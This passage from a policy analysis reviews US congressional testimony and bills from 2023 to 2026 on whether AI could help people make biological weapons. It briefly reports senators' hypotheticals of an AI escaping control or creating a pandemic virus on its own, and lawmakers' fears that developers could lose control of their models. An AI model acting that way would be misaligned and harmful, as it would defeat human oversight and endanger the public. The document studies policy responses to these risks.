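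Two words in Altman's threshold, "help" and "novel", would have been hard to write into law. Even a textbook can help, so the law would need to specify how much help counts and compared with what. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published two months before his testimony, already reported that the model shortened research on dangerous subjects. "Novel" is too narrow if read literally, because it would exempt a model that explained how to recreate smallpox, which is not a new virus. Although Altman's reply was improvised, it was one of the few concrete suggestions in 2023 about which biological ability should trigger a federal rule.

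Altman's preference for thresholds based on capabilities rather than computing power also has an advantage in biology. He wanted regulators to concentrate on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders and to spare start-ups and open-source projects, but he conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". A capability threshold could catch a small model trained on dangerous biological data, which a computing threshold would miss. However, nobody knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it, and reliable tests did not exist.

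Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. This approach works for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank knows how it uses the system and can report it. A person planning an attack will not report the use, so a rule against it has little effect on the model until after the harm. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called for checks both before and after a model's release.

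### A disagreement over the information barrier

On 19 September 2023, the Homeland Security committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight held a hearing on advanced technology and national security. Hassan chaired it, and Mitt Romney of Utah was the senior Republican. Three witnesses discussed biology at some length and disagreed about how much AI mattered.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, made the strongest claim about existing models. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) stated that they were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics", including with conceiving, designing and carrying out the attacks. Without safeguards, he expected each generation of AI to lower the barriers further, until one person acting alone could start a pandemic that killed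 millions, though he did not say when. Machines that make DNA were also getting cheaper and more common, which gave more people the means to create new diseases.

Hassan asked about the risk and how to reduce it. She mentioned a researcher who had told senators at a closed forum the week before that his team had obtained biological weapon instructions from Meta's AI system. Alstott replied that RAND was still working out how large the risk was, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023). RAND was running an experiment to compare how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. The experiment was not finished, and he would not discuss the intermediate results.

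This was the right kind of study because it would measure uplift, but Alstott reached his conclusion before it had produced a result. His word "assisting" could describe a large effect or a trivial one, since a library can also assist an attacker. He was more careful in answering Hassan than in his prepared text, where he cited no experiment and gave one reference, to earlier testimony by Matheny, his own organization's president.

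Alstott also argued that information matters more for pandemics than for other weapons. Someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material. An attacker with a contagious virus needs no such stockpile, because people's bodies make more of it. "All of our cells are the factories for a pandemic," he said. He excluded anthrax, which does not spread this way, so an attacker must produce it in quantity. He therefore regarded information and expertise as the last barriers to a biological attack. He mentioned "fairly recent close-ish calls within the classified record", which the public could not check.

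The point about quantity is sound, but an attacker still has to obtain or build a working sample, so written knowledge alone is not the last barrier. If "information" also includes the laboratory skills needed to do this, a chatbot can supply only part of it.

Dewey Murdick, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, disagreed with Alstott at the same hearing. He acknowledged the "very well laid out concern" about chatbots and pathogens, but counted the technology among advances that might prove less transformative than people had thought. He said "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that screening DNA sequences and better managing the country's large stores of genomic data probably deserved a higher priority.

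Alstott and Murdick both thought the information barrier was weak, but they drew opposite conclusions. Alstott thought anything that lowered it was dangerous because it was the only barrier left, while Murdick thought it was already so low that lowering it further would change little. Murdick did not spell this out, but if the information is easy to get and nobody has yet caused a pandemic on purpose, something else must be stopping attackers, such as a lack of skill, materials or desire. AI could still weaken that obstacle, for instance by coaching someone through a failed experiment, so Murdick's argument applies better to a chatbot that recites facts than to one that can troubleshoot. Neither witness offered data, and no senator asked them to resolve the disagreement.

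Murdick asked for systematic monitoring of the threats that Congress ranked lower, so that it would not forget them, and for both voluntary and mandatory reporting of incidents in which AI causes harm. Incident reports suit frequent, small harms. They would give little warning of an attack that nobody had yet attempted, though a company could report suspicious requests. He also proposed that people might need a license to use certain models, as they do to drive a car. Bengio had suggested similar licensed access in July.

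Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described AI as part of a longer trend in which dangerous work that once required a government was becoming cheap enough for small groups. The American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists, and officials then thought this was the smallest program that could succeed. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with a handful of scientists, although its attempts failed. Allen argued that gene-editing techniques such as CRISPR had since cut the cost so far that even amateurs could modify viruses.

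Allen did not mention AI in this part of his testimony. If he was right, most of the fall in the barrier came from biotechnology, and a law that covered only AI would address a small share of it. Someone who can edit a virus's genes must still know which edit would make it more dangerous, and amateurs generally do not. Allen brought up AI in connection with this knowledge, in a later answer to Romney. Federal controls apply to listed pathogens, so a laboratory that wants anthrax, which is listed, must deal with regulations. AI could help someone create a pathogen that is on no list. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would then have to recognize a danger that nobody had made or tested, and Allen called research on how to do this some of the most promising work the government could fund.

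### What Alstott wanted Congress to require

Alstott asked for six measures, and his written statement gives several of them numbers:

1. Owners of computing clusters large enough to train powerful AI, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, would report them to the government, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large jobs.
2. Developers would protect their models against theft. The rule could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), several times more than any earlier system.
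3. Independent assessors would examine these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back any that were not safe enough.
4. Companies and agencies would be able to share safety problems without being penalized for it.
5. Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, would have to know who their customers are.
6. Someone would screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA.

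The first three measures would have regulated large AI developers. They resemble Amodei's proposals but start earlier, with the hardware, and include an assessment before training. The 10^26 threshold would have applied to no existing model, even though Alstott believed existing models could help an attacker. It would also have missed most biological design tools, which need far less computing power than a leading LLM. The last two measures would have covered both existing models and biological design tools. A threshold as short as 50 base pairs makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering a virus in small pieces.

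Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. When James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked what "responsible AI" meant, Alstott replied that nobody defines a responsible rocket, but the government refuses launches that point at people's houses. On this reasoning, a regulator could act on one or two severe dangers without settling every question about AI. The analogy is limited, because engineers can calculate where a rocket will go, while Alstott had told the subcommittee that the science of testing AI for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage.

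He also said no federal agency clearly had the job of stopping an AI system likely to get millions of people killed, although the Department of Transportation could handle self-driving cars and the health department could handle medical AI. He thought Congress could give the job to a new agency or to the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Allen warned that the government was short of specialists in both AI and biosecurity, so whichever agency got the job would struggle to staff it.

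### Tom Inglesby and the physical step

Tom Inglesby, a physician, had the most public health experience of the witnesses. He directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and how to prevent them. On 8 November 2023, nine days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Inglesby testified before the HELP Committee's Subcommittee on Primary Health and Retirement Security, which Markey chaired. The hearing was about AI in health care, and Inglesby began with its likely benefits, such as earlier diagnosis and faster vaccine development.

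In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, Inglesby (2023) asked the senators to focus on two biological dangers. AI might make it faster or easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or now exist only in laboratories. It might also help someone create a new biological agent that could start a pandemic. He thought people could misuse LLMs and biological design tools in these ways "now or in the foreseeable future". His list would correct the literal reading of Altman's threshold, because it gives the return of a known virus the same weight as the creation of a new one.

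Inglesby called the evidence preliminary and wrote that the risks clearly needed more study. But he had received briefings on early technical work by research teams outside government, and he found the results "quite worrying". He did not name the teams or describe their methods. To show that leaders in the AI industry shared his concern, he cited a Reuters report on the July hearing at which Amodei had testified. Amodei and Alstott had both cited Matheny. Such references show that informed people were worried, but a senator could easily mistake them for several independent findings.

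Inglesby made three requests of Congress, all building on the executive order. The order required only federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Inglesby wanted the health department to have the power and budget to apply this rule to every buyer, and he wanted suppliers to check customers as well as orders. His center, other researchers and DNA companies had been calling for a screening framework. He wanted the check at what he called the "digital-to-physical" boundary.

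He also asked for a quick assessment of whether the order would adequately address the gravest biological risks or whether Congress needed to act soon. Finally, he wanted a law requiring developers to use red teaming and other evaluations to test models with significant dual-use risks, meaning models useful for both good and harmful ends. An agency would audit the models and report to Congress on what powers it would need if a model failed.

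Inglesby's request was more cautious than Amodei's and Alstott's. They wanted the government to be able to stop a model that failed testing, while he asked for mandatory tests first and advice on enforcement afterwards. His approach would have been easier to pass and would have given Congress better evidence before it wrote enforcement rules, but in the meantime an agency that found a dangerous model might have had no power over it. However, his wording covered models according to their risk and set no minimum size, so it could have applied to biological design tools below Alstott's threshold.

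### How soon, for whom, and which remedy

| Witness | How soon | Who would gain | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | No date | States, especially China, and thieves of American models | Biodefense spending, tracking of AI hardware, caution about open release |
| Altman | With future models, no date | Not specified | Licenses and tests above a capability threshold |
| Alstott | Some help already, one-person pandemics later | Nonstate actors, eventually individuals | Independent assessment of frontier models, DNA screening |
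| Murdick | Information already easy to get without AI | Nobody in particular | DNA screening, control of genomic data, monitoring |
| Allen | Already under way, mainly through biotechnology | Small groups and amateurs | Research on detecting pathogens that are on no list |
| Inglesby | Now or in the foreseeable future | Malicious actors in general | DNA screening for all buyers, mandatory tests and audits |

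Amodei's forecast of two to three years drew so much attention partly because none of these other witnesses gave a date that later events could prove wrong. Alstott's claim that AI could already assist an attacker sounds more urgent than Amodei's forecast, but it claims less, because Amodei predicted that AI would fill in all the missing steps. Both claims could be true, and a senator who heard only that AI "can help" would not know which one a witness meant.

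The witnesses also seldom separated novices from experts. Inglesby wrote that AI could "accelerate, simplify, or enable" the creation of a dangerous agent, three verbs that suggest different users. Speed mostly helps people who can already do the work, simplicity helps people who cannot, and enabling something new could matter most to a well-equipped state. This distinction affects what Congress should do, because a chatbot's refusal may hinder an amateur but does little to stop a government that can train its own model. That is one reason Matheny's concern with China led him to focus on hardware and biodefense.

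Support for better screening of synthetic DNA was much broader than support for any rule on AI models. Alstott and Inglesby wanted to make screening mandatory, Murdick ranked it above measures aimed at chatbots, and Allen wanted research to improve it. They could agree on screening without settling how much AI helps attackers, because it would obstruct an attacker whether the design came from a chatbot, a design tool or a published paper. It would do less against a state that makes its own DNA or someone who steals a sample from a laboratory.

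The witnesses disagreed about which AI models to control. Alstott wanted to start with the largest models, Altman with models that had a particular ability, and Inglesby with any model that posed a significant risk. Biological design tools were the hardest case, because a rule broad enough to cover them could burden thousands of ordinary researchers. The question was still open two years later, when Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define the "narrow subset" of biological models that endanger society.

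## How members of Congress framed the threat

No senator at the July 2023 hearing disputed Amodei's warning about biological weapons, but only one asked about it. Members who worried about AI and biology had to compete for attention with colleagues who worried more about elections, privacy, jobs or China, and each concern suggested a different remedy. For example, people who fear that dangerous knowledge will spread tend to want licenses and tests, which people who fear losing a race with China may not want.

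### The questions of 25 July 2023

Five senators attended that hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript: Blumenthal, Hawley, Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, and Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They raised 21 subjects with the witnesses, counting each question and its follow-ups as one. Blumenthal raised the only two that concerned biology.

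| Senator | Subjects | On biology | What the senator asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | 9 | 2 | Elections, citizens' right to sue, countermeasures against superhuman AI that might make a virus, foreign competitors, shutting systems down, chatbots that act on the internet, incident reports, qualifications for biological testers, open models |
| Hawley (R) | 5 | 0 | Google's stake in Anthropic, chips and Taiwan, low-paid workers in Kenya, what Congress should do first, property rights in personal data |
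| Klobuchar (D) | 4 | 0 | Fake election material, scams, control of one's name, image and voice, researchers' access to social media data |
| Blackburn (R) | 3 | 0 | Privacy, whether the industry could regulate itself, artists' income |
| Ossoff (D) | 0 | 0 | None |

Grouping the questions differently would change the totals, but Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn still asked none about biology. Hawley came closest when he asked what Congress should do right away, and Amodei returned to the biological risks in his answer. Hawley then asked whether AI companies should pay people for using their data.

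Klobuchar asked how to stop scammers from imitating a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Blackburn said the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman. Constituents could already complain about these problems, while the biological danger was a forecast. Senators also had only seven minutes per round, and they could ask about biology in the private briefings that Amodei offered. The count therefore measures what they chose to raise in public, not how worried they were.

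Even Blumenthal put elections first, remarking that there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". But he had already brought up biology in his opening statement, telling the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Of the three witnesses, only Amodei gave a timeline for biology during the hearing, of two to three years. Blumenthal again presented the short end of an uncertain range as a shared view when he said that all three seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio reminded him that it could take a couple of decades.

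Blumenthal also conflated two dangers. Amodei had warned about people who use AI to make weapons, but Blumenthal asked about a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own", decide that Joe Biden should not be president, or poison Washington's water supply. Amodei distinguished the two dangers in his answer. The difference matters for legislation. Blumenthal later asked about requiring developers to be able to shut a system down, which could help against a system that escapes control but does little about a person who has already received useful instructions from one that is working normally.

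In *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz reported for Reuters that senators of both parties were alarmed about malevolent uses of AI and focused on biology. This fairly describes Amodei's testimony and some of what Blumenthal said. But the only Republican Bartz quoted was Hawley, who wanted safeguards to make sure AI was "actually good for the American people". In the transcript, Hawley says this just after listing his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and he does not mention biology. The two parties agreed instead on wanting federal rules, which Blumenthal called "bipartisan unanimity" in his closing remarks.

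### Weapons, licenses and the atomic bomb

Blumenthal treated AI as a dangerous technology whose spread the government should control. He wanted companies doing high-risk development to be licensed, and he wanted testing by independent parties or, preferably, by a new federal body. This body would also fund research on countermeasures, because he did not want it to be "just a passive, rules-of-the-road maker". His proposals came closer to what Amodei had requested than any other remedies members discussed.

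Members who thought this way compared AI with nuclear weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Hawley said at the May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman that AI might prove as destructive as the atomic bomb. In July, Blumenthal brought up Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and he cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that people achieve what others call impossible. These examples were an argument both for taking forecasts about AI seriously and for believing that the government could meet the challenge.

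Near the end of the hearing, Bengio repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow nuclear bombs to be open source if they were software. Blumenthal called the comparison "apt". He said he had been reading a biography of Oppenheimer, and that whenever he thought about AI he could not help thinking of nuclear bombs, but also of peaceful atomic energy.

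Hinton's question points to a weakness in the nuclear comparison as a guide to policy. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make. Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost. The comparison therefore supports checking models before release, but the methods used to control nuclear material would not work once a model is public. For biology, a closer equivalent to uranium would be synthetic DNA, which an attacker might have to buy.

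### The letter about LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days someone had posted the full model on a public file-sharing network. On 6 June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Their letter lists spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as possible misuses but does not mention biological weapons (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2023).

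As an example of what worried them, the senators said LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT would refuse. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and that keeping AI in a few hands could entrench the largest companies. But they argued that a company that keeps control of its model can respond to abuse, while an open model will always be available to bad actors. They asked Meta whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, considered giving researchers access without handing over the model, or set a policy on when a model was too capable to publish.

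Seven weeks later, Amodei also argued that nobody can withdraw a published model, this time about biology. The argument is much stronger for biology because a single successful attack could do enormous harm, whereas society already lives with a good deal of fraud. Even so, when Blumenthal raised LLaMA at the July hearing, his example of abuse was an image generator that people had modified to make sexual pictures without consent. Bengio mentioned bioweapons in his reply.

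Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, called the Senate letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak "a threat made to open source" in an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He thought open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and companies with closed models see it as competition. The letter only asked questions, but it came from two senators who were planning legislation, so Meta had reason to read it as pressure.

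The day after the letter, Hawley proposed requiring licenses for companies working on generative AI "to protect consumers and promote transparency", according to his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*. This purpose could attract senators who were not thinking about pandemics, which made the coalition for licensing larger but left open what regulators would test before granting a license. A regulator told to protect consumers might check for fraud and leaks of personal data but not for what information a model could provide about viruses.

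### Public health as national security

Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd focused on biology. In statements that Markey's office released with their two bills in July 2023, both warned that the government might be caught unprepared. Markey said that it had "fallen behind before" on emerging technologies and that Americans could face the consequences for decades. Budd said it "must not be caught flat-footed" by AI-generated biological or chemical weapons. They treated assessing the danger and preparing for it as the first task, which both bills assigned to the health department.

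Markey also said that protecting the nation's health security was "an issue of national security", not a Democratic or Republican one. This was a sensible way to appeal to both parties, and it helped that the bills required nothing of AI companies and gave no one the power to block a model. Four outside groups endorsed the risk assessment bill, including Inglesby's center at Johns Hopkins and the Institute for Progress. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the institute, said the bill would make the country more resilient to biological threats, whether engineered, accidental or natural. An advantage of preparedness over rules for AI models is that much of it is worth having even if the forecasts about AI are wrong, but it does nothing to stop a model from helping an attacker.

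### Regret over social media

A more common theme was that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. According to the Brennan Center, Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". In July he warned against again choosing "to delay and disregard the dangers". Klobuchar feared that without quick action the effort would become partisan and then stall. Blackburn said that nobody had built social media to harm children, yet she and Blumenthal had spent nearly four years investigating how it did.

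Hawley blamed the same companies for both problems, saying of Google, Microsoft and Meta, "It's all the same people." He described a dystopia in which two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, he said workers in Kenya had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, and he called this an old story of exploitation.

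Some members wanted both lawsuits and a regulator to hold AI companies accountable. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Hawley argued that rights mean nothing to people who cannot go to court to enforce them. Blumenthal also wanted "a cop on the AI beat."

Lawsuits work for harms such as fraud or defamation, where a victim can identify the company and the damage, but they would work badly for a pandemic. Victims would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay. Fear of ruin might still make developers more careful beforehand, which was Russell's argument for recalls, but only if they thought an attack was likely enough to plan for.

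### China, and the case for restraint

Hawley asked Amodei whether the United States should limit or ban components made in China, and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. He wanted to separate American supply chains from China quickly, so he supported one of Amodei's requests, securing the supply of chips, without mentioning the biological threat that Amodei had given as a reason for urgency. Jason Matheny had connected China with biological weapons before another committee in March, but the senators who spoke about China in July did not.

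Other members feared that rules would help China. According to the defense news outlet C4ISRNET, Representative Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, wondered at a House hearing whether American respect for individual rights would let China get "very far ahead of us". William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, worried at the same hearing that complex regulation would drive businesses abroad. In a transcript of a June 2023 House hearing, published by Hendrix, a member says that the leading country in AI will have a decisive advantage, but adds that progress need not come at the expense of safety.

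Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was the clearest opponent of new rules. "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," he said in June 2023, as quoted in Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation* (2023). That autumn he objected to requiring companies to get prior approval for new AI. He accepted that the technology carried risks but thought Congress understood too little to judge them, according to Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives* summarizes his statement for a hearing on transparency, in which he warned that fear of new technology could produce a "regulatory superstructure" and make the country less competitive against China.

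Cruz's point about ignorance has merit. Amodei also thought the available tests were poor, and a regulator that relied on them could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. But Amodei wanted Congress to start with those tests and improve them, while Cruz wanted it to hold back and pass narrow laws against specific harms. His example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill on revenge and deepfake pornography, which he praised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

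Such a law works because the harm is visible and the law can forbid the act that causes it. Biological attacks are already illegal, so another ban would add little, and waiting for visible harm could mean waiting for a pandemic. But a narrow law can also take effect before any harm occurs. Mandatory screening of DNA orders, for example, would be about as targeted as Cruz wanted and would not require anyone to approve an AI model.

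### Studies of how Congress talked about AI

Researchers who looked at more than one hearing also found that members focused on other subjects. The tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress used AI to sort the topics of 28 hearings held in 2023. According to its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Republicans were far more likely to raise China and competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor. Its summary does not mention biological weapons. The coalition has an interest in light regulation. Individual members could also depart from the pattern, as Hawley did when he asked about Kenyan workers.

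Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the transcripts of all six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies building it served American values. She noticed that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman had said that AI systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. He treated Amodei's forecast much as he had treated Altman's statement. Dropping the qualifications made both the hopes and the fears sound more certain.

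Leach set out to find industry influence, and she sometimes reads too much into a remark. Blumenthal said at the July hearing that he did not think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", which she takes as unwillingness to consider slowing AI at all. But at the same hearing he called for licenses and outside tests, which would have delayed a company whose model failed.

*What Washington Says About AGI* is a broader but rougher survey. Its author had one AI model collect public statements by every sitting member of Congress and another score them. The author calls the scores noisy, and the search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Members of both parties focused on China. About 20 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously. Only one of the quotations given for them is about biology, from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, who said that "bad guys" could use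 AI to create new pandemics that would be extremely hard to defend against.

AI's biological risks were still not a leading concern in Congress by 2026. At a House roundtable that April, members raised fake pornography, federal workers' use of chatbots, and military systems that might refuse to attack, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). By September, fear that developers could lose control of their models was driving new proposals from both parties. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traces that fear to a series of cyber incidents.

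## Bills for AI biosecurity risk assessments and a preparedness strategy

Senators Markey and Budd wrote two bills, one for a risk assessment and one for a preparedness strategy. S. 2399 would have required ASPR to study whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. S. 2346 would have required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI. Both bills were short, authorized no money and placed no duty on AI developers. Neither got past committee on its own.

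### The risk assessment bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), S. 2399, would have added a subsection to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which creates the post of ASPR and lists its duties. The subsection would have required ASPR to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether advances in AI could help develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The bill names open-source models and LLMs only as examples of such advances, so ASPR could also have included biological design tools, which the bill doesn't mention. The bill also covers unintentional development, such as a scientist using AI to design something more dangerous than intended.

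ASPR already had a similar duty. The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* requires it to keep a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency, working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Defense and others. S. 2399 attached the AI study to this duty, so ASPR could have done the study without a new law, and the bill would mainly have made it mandatory. In December 2022, Congress had also ordered a new White House pandemic office to report every two years on current and emerging biological threats, starting in mid-2024, but neither that requirement nor ASPR's existing duty mentions AI.

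The bill also allowed, but did not require, ASPR to monitor and research global biological catastrophes and to include a summary of its assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, the government's plan for health emergencies. The U.S. Code requires a new edition of that strategy every four years, counting from 2018, so if Congress had passed the bill in 2023 or 2024, the next edition would have been due in 2026. By then, Amodei's two-to-three-year timeframe would have been nearly over or already past. The bill set no earlier deadline and required no separate report to Congress.

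Some published summaries overstate what the bill requires. The law firm Akin wrote in *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) that ASPR would have to issue a report. The entry *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the summary in the national strategy as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's official summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), correctly gives the strategy summary as one example of what ASPR might do.

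The main task is also poorly worded. An agency can assess whether AI could help make a weapon, but it is hard to say what it means to implement an activity "to address whether" AI could, or what ASPR should do if the answer is yes. Congress would also have learned little from a yes, because the bill allowed ASPR to measure uplift but did not require it to.

### The strategy bill

Senator Budd was the lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate bill *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (S. 2346, 2023). It would have given the Secretary of HHS 180 days from enactment to send Congress a strategy for protecting public health against the misuse of AI. The strategy would have had to set out the department's duties and goals, with metrics for judging success, and identify gaps in the country's public health capabilities and ways to close them. It would also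 have had to include ways to reduce at least two risks: the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

Resistance to treatment is a good example of a problem that belongs with HHS, because ASPR, which is part of HHS, oversees the development and purchase of drugs and vaccines for emergencies. A pathogen designed to resist them could make part of the national stockpile useless. Unlike S. 2399, S. 2346 told HHS to consult the makers of such drugs and vaccines, along with people who understand AI. It also defined AI, by reference to a 2018 defense law, while S. 2399 left the term undefined.

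Congressional committees would have received the strategy "in a manner that does not compromise national security", which would have allowed HHS to classify some of it. The bill did not require a public version or updates. The lack of updates was a serious omission because AI was changing so quickly that a strategy written in early 2024 would have described the models of 2023.

S. 2346 would also have amended section 2811 so that ASPR's role in coordinating the federal health response included any response covered by the new strategy. The law already had a similar clause for cybersecurity incidents that threaten the nation's health, which lets ASPR coordinate help for hospitals after a cyberattack but gives it no authority over the companies that make their software. The AI clause would likewise have given ASPR no authority over AI developers. Its practical effect would probably have been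 small, since ASPR already coordinated the response to pandemics and doctors would treat the victims in much the same way whether or not AI had helped to start one.

| | S. 2399, risk assessment | S. 2346, strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 19 July 2023, by Markey with Budd | 18 July 2023, by Budd with Markey |
| Who must act | ASPR | Secretary of HHS |
| Main task | Assess whether AI can help develop biological or chemical weapons | Write a strategy for preparedness and response |
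| Deadline | None | 180 days after enactment |
| What Congress would receive | Possibly a summary in a four-yearly strategy | The strategy, perhaps partly classified |
| Change to section 2811 | A new subsection (h) | A new clause in (b)(4)(D) |
| New money | None | None |
| Duty on AI developers | None | None |

### Two drafts and two House numbers

The websites of Senators Budd and Markey have different drafts of S. 2399, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. Budd's site has an early version with the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks" and a grammatical error in its statement of purpose. Markey's site has the version he introduced, which corrects the error and changes the heading to "Assessment of emerging risks of artificial intelligence".

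The instructions to ASPR are identical in both drafts and in the introduced bill. The word "regular" was removed only from the heading, and no version set how often ASPR would have to repeat its assessment. All three describe their purpose at the top as covering AI "or other emerging technology fields", but the instructions cover only AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023) repeated the broader description.

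In the House, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the companion bill on 18 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) is numbered H.R. 4704 and has the same heading and grammatical slip as the earlier draft. Akin gave the number as H.R. 4702, which belongs to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), a bill on screening DNA orders. Eshoo introduced both bills on the same day, which probably explains the mistake.

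### What happened to the bills

Both Senate bills went to the HELP Committee, on which Markey and Budd sat, and neither has any recorded action after that. The House bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which referred it to its Subcommittee on Health on 21 July 2023, the last action LegiScan lists (*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, 2023). The House bill had three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, 2023). Budd was the only cosponsor of S. 2399. The sponsors' best chance was the HELP Committee's bill to renew PAHPA, which included AI provisions but did not pass. All three standalone bills expired when the 118th Congress ended.

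Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill as S. 501 on 10 February 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) has the same provisions as the 2023 version, despite considerable advances in AI since then. The next day's announcement, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), covered this bill but not the risk assessment. S. 501 was still with the HELP Committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025).

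Other members have since proposed their own assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes S. 4363, which would require the next national biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology and ways to modernize the rules. It also cites S. 3952, which would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI and would guard against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. In the House, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), listed by the tracking site Bill Sponsor, focuses on terrorism.

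Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in 2026. It would give the White House 90 days to assess how well the government oversees biological risks, including who is responsible for what and where resources fall short. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) called this assessment "a first practical step" and expected the findings to lead directly to executive action or legislation. Unlike S. 2399, which would have had ASPR study the technology, this bill would examine the government's own defenses, which officials can do without help from AI companies.

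### Reasons to study first

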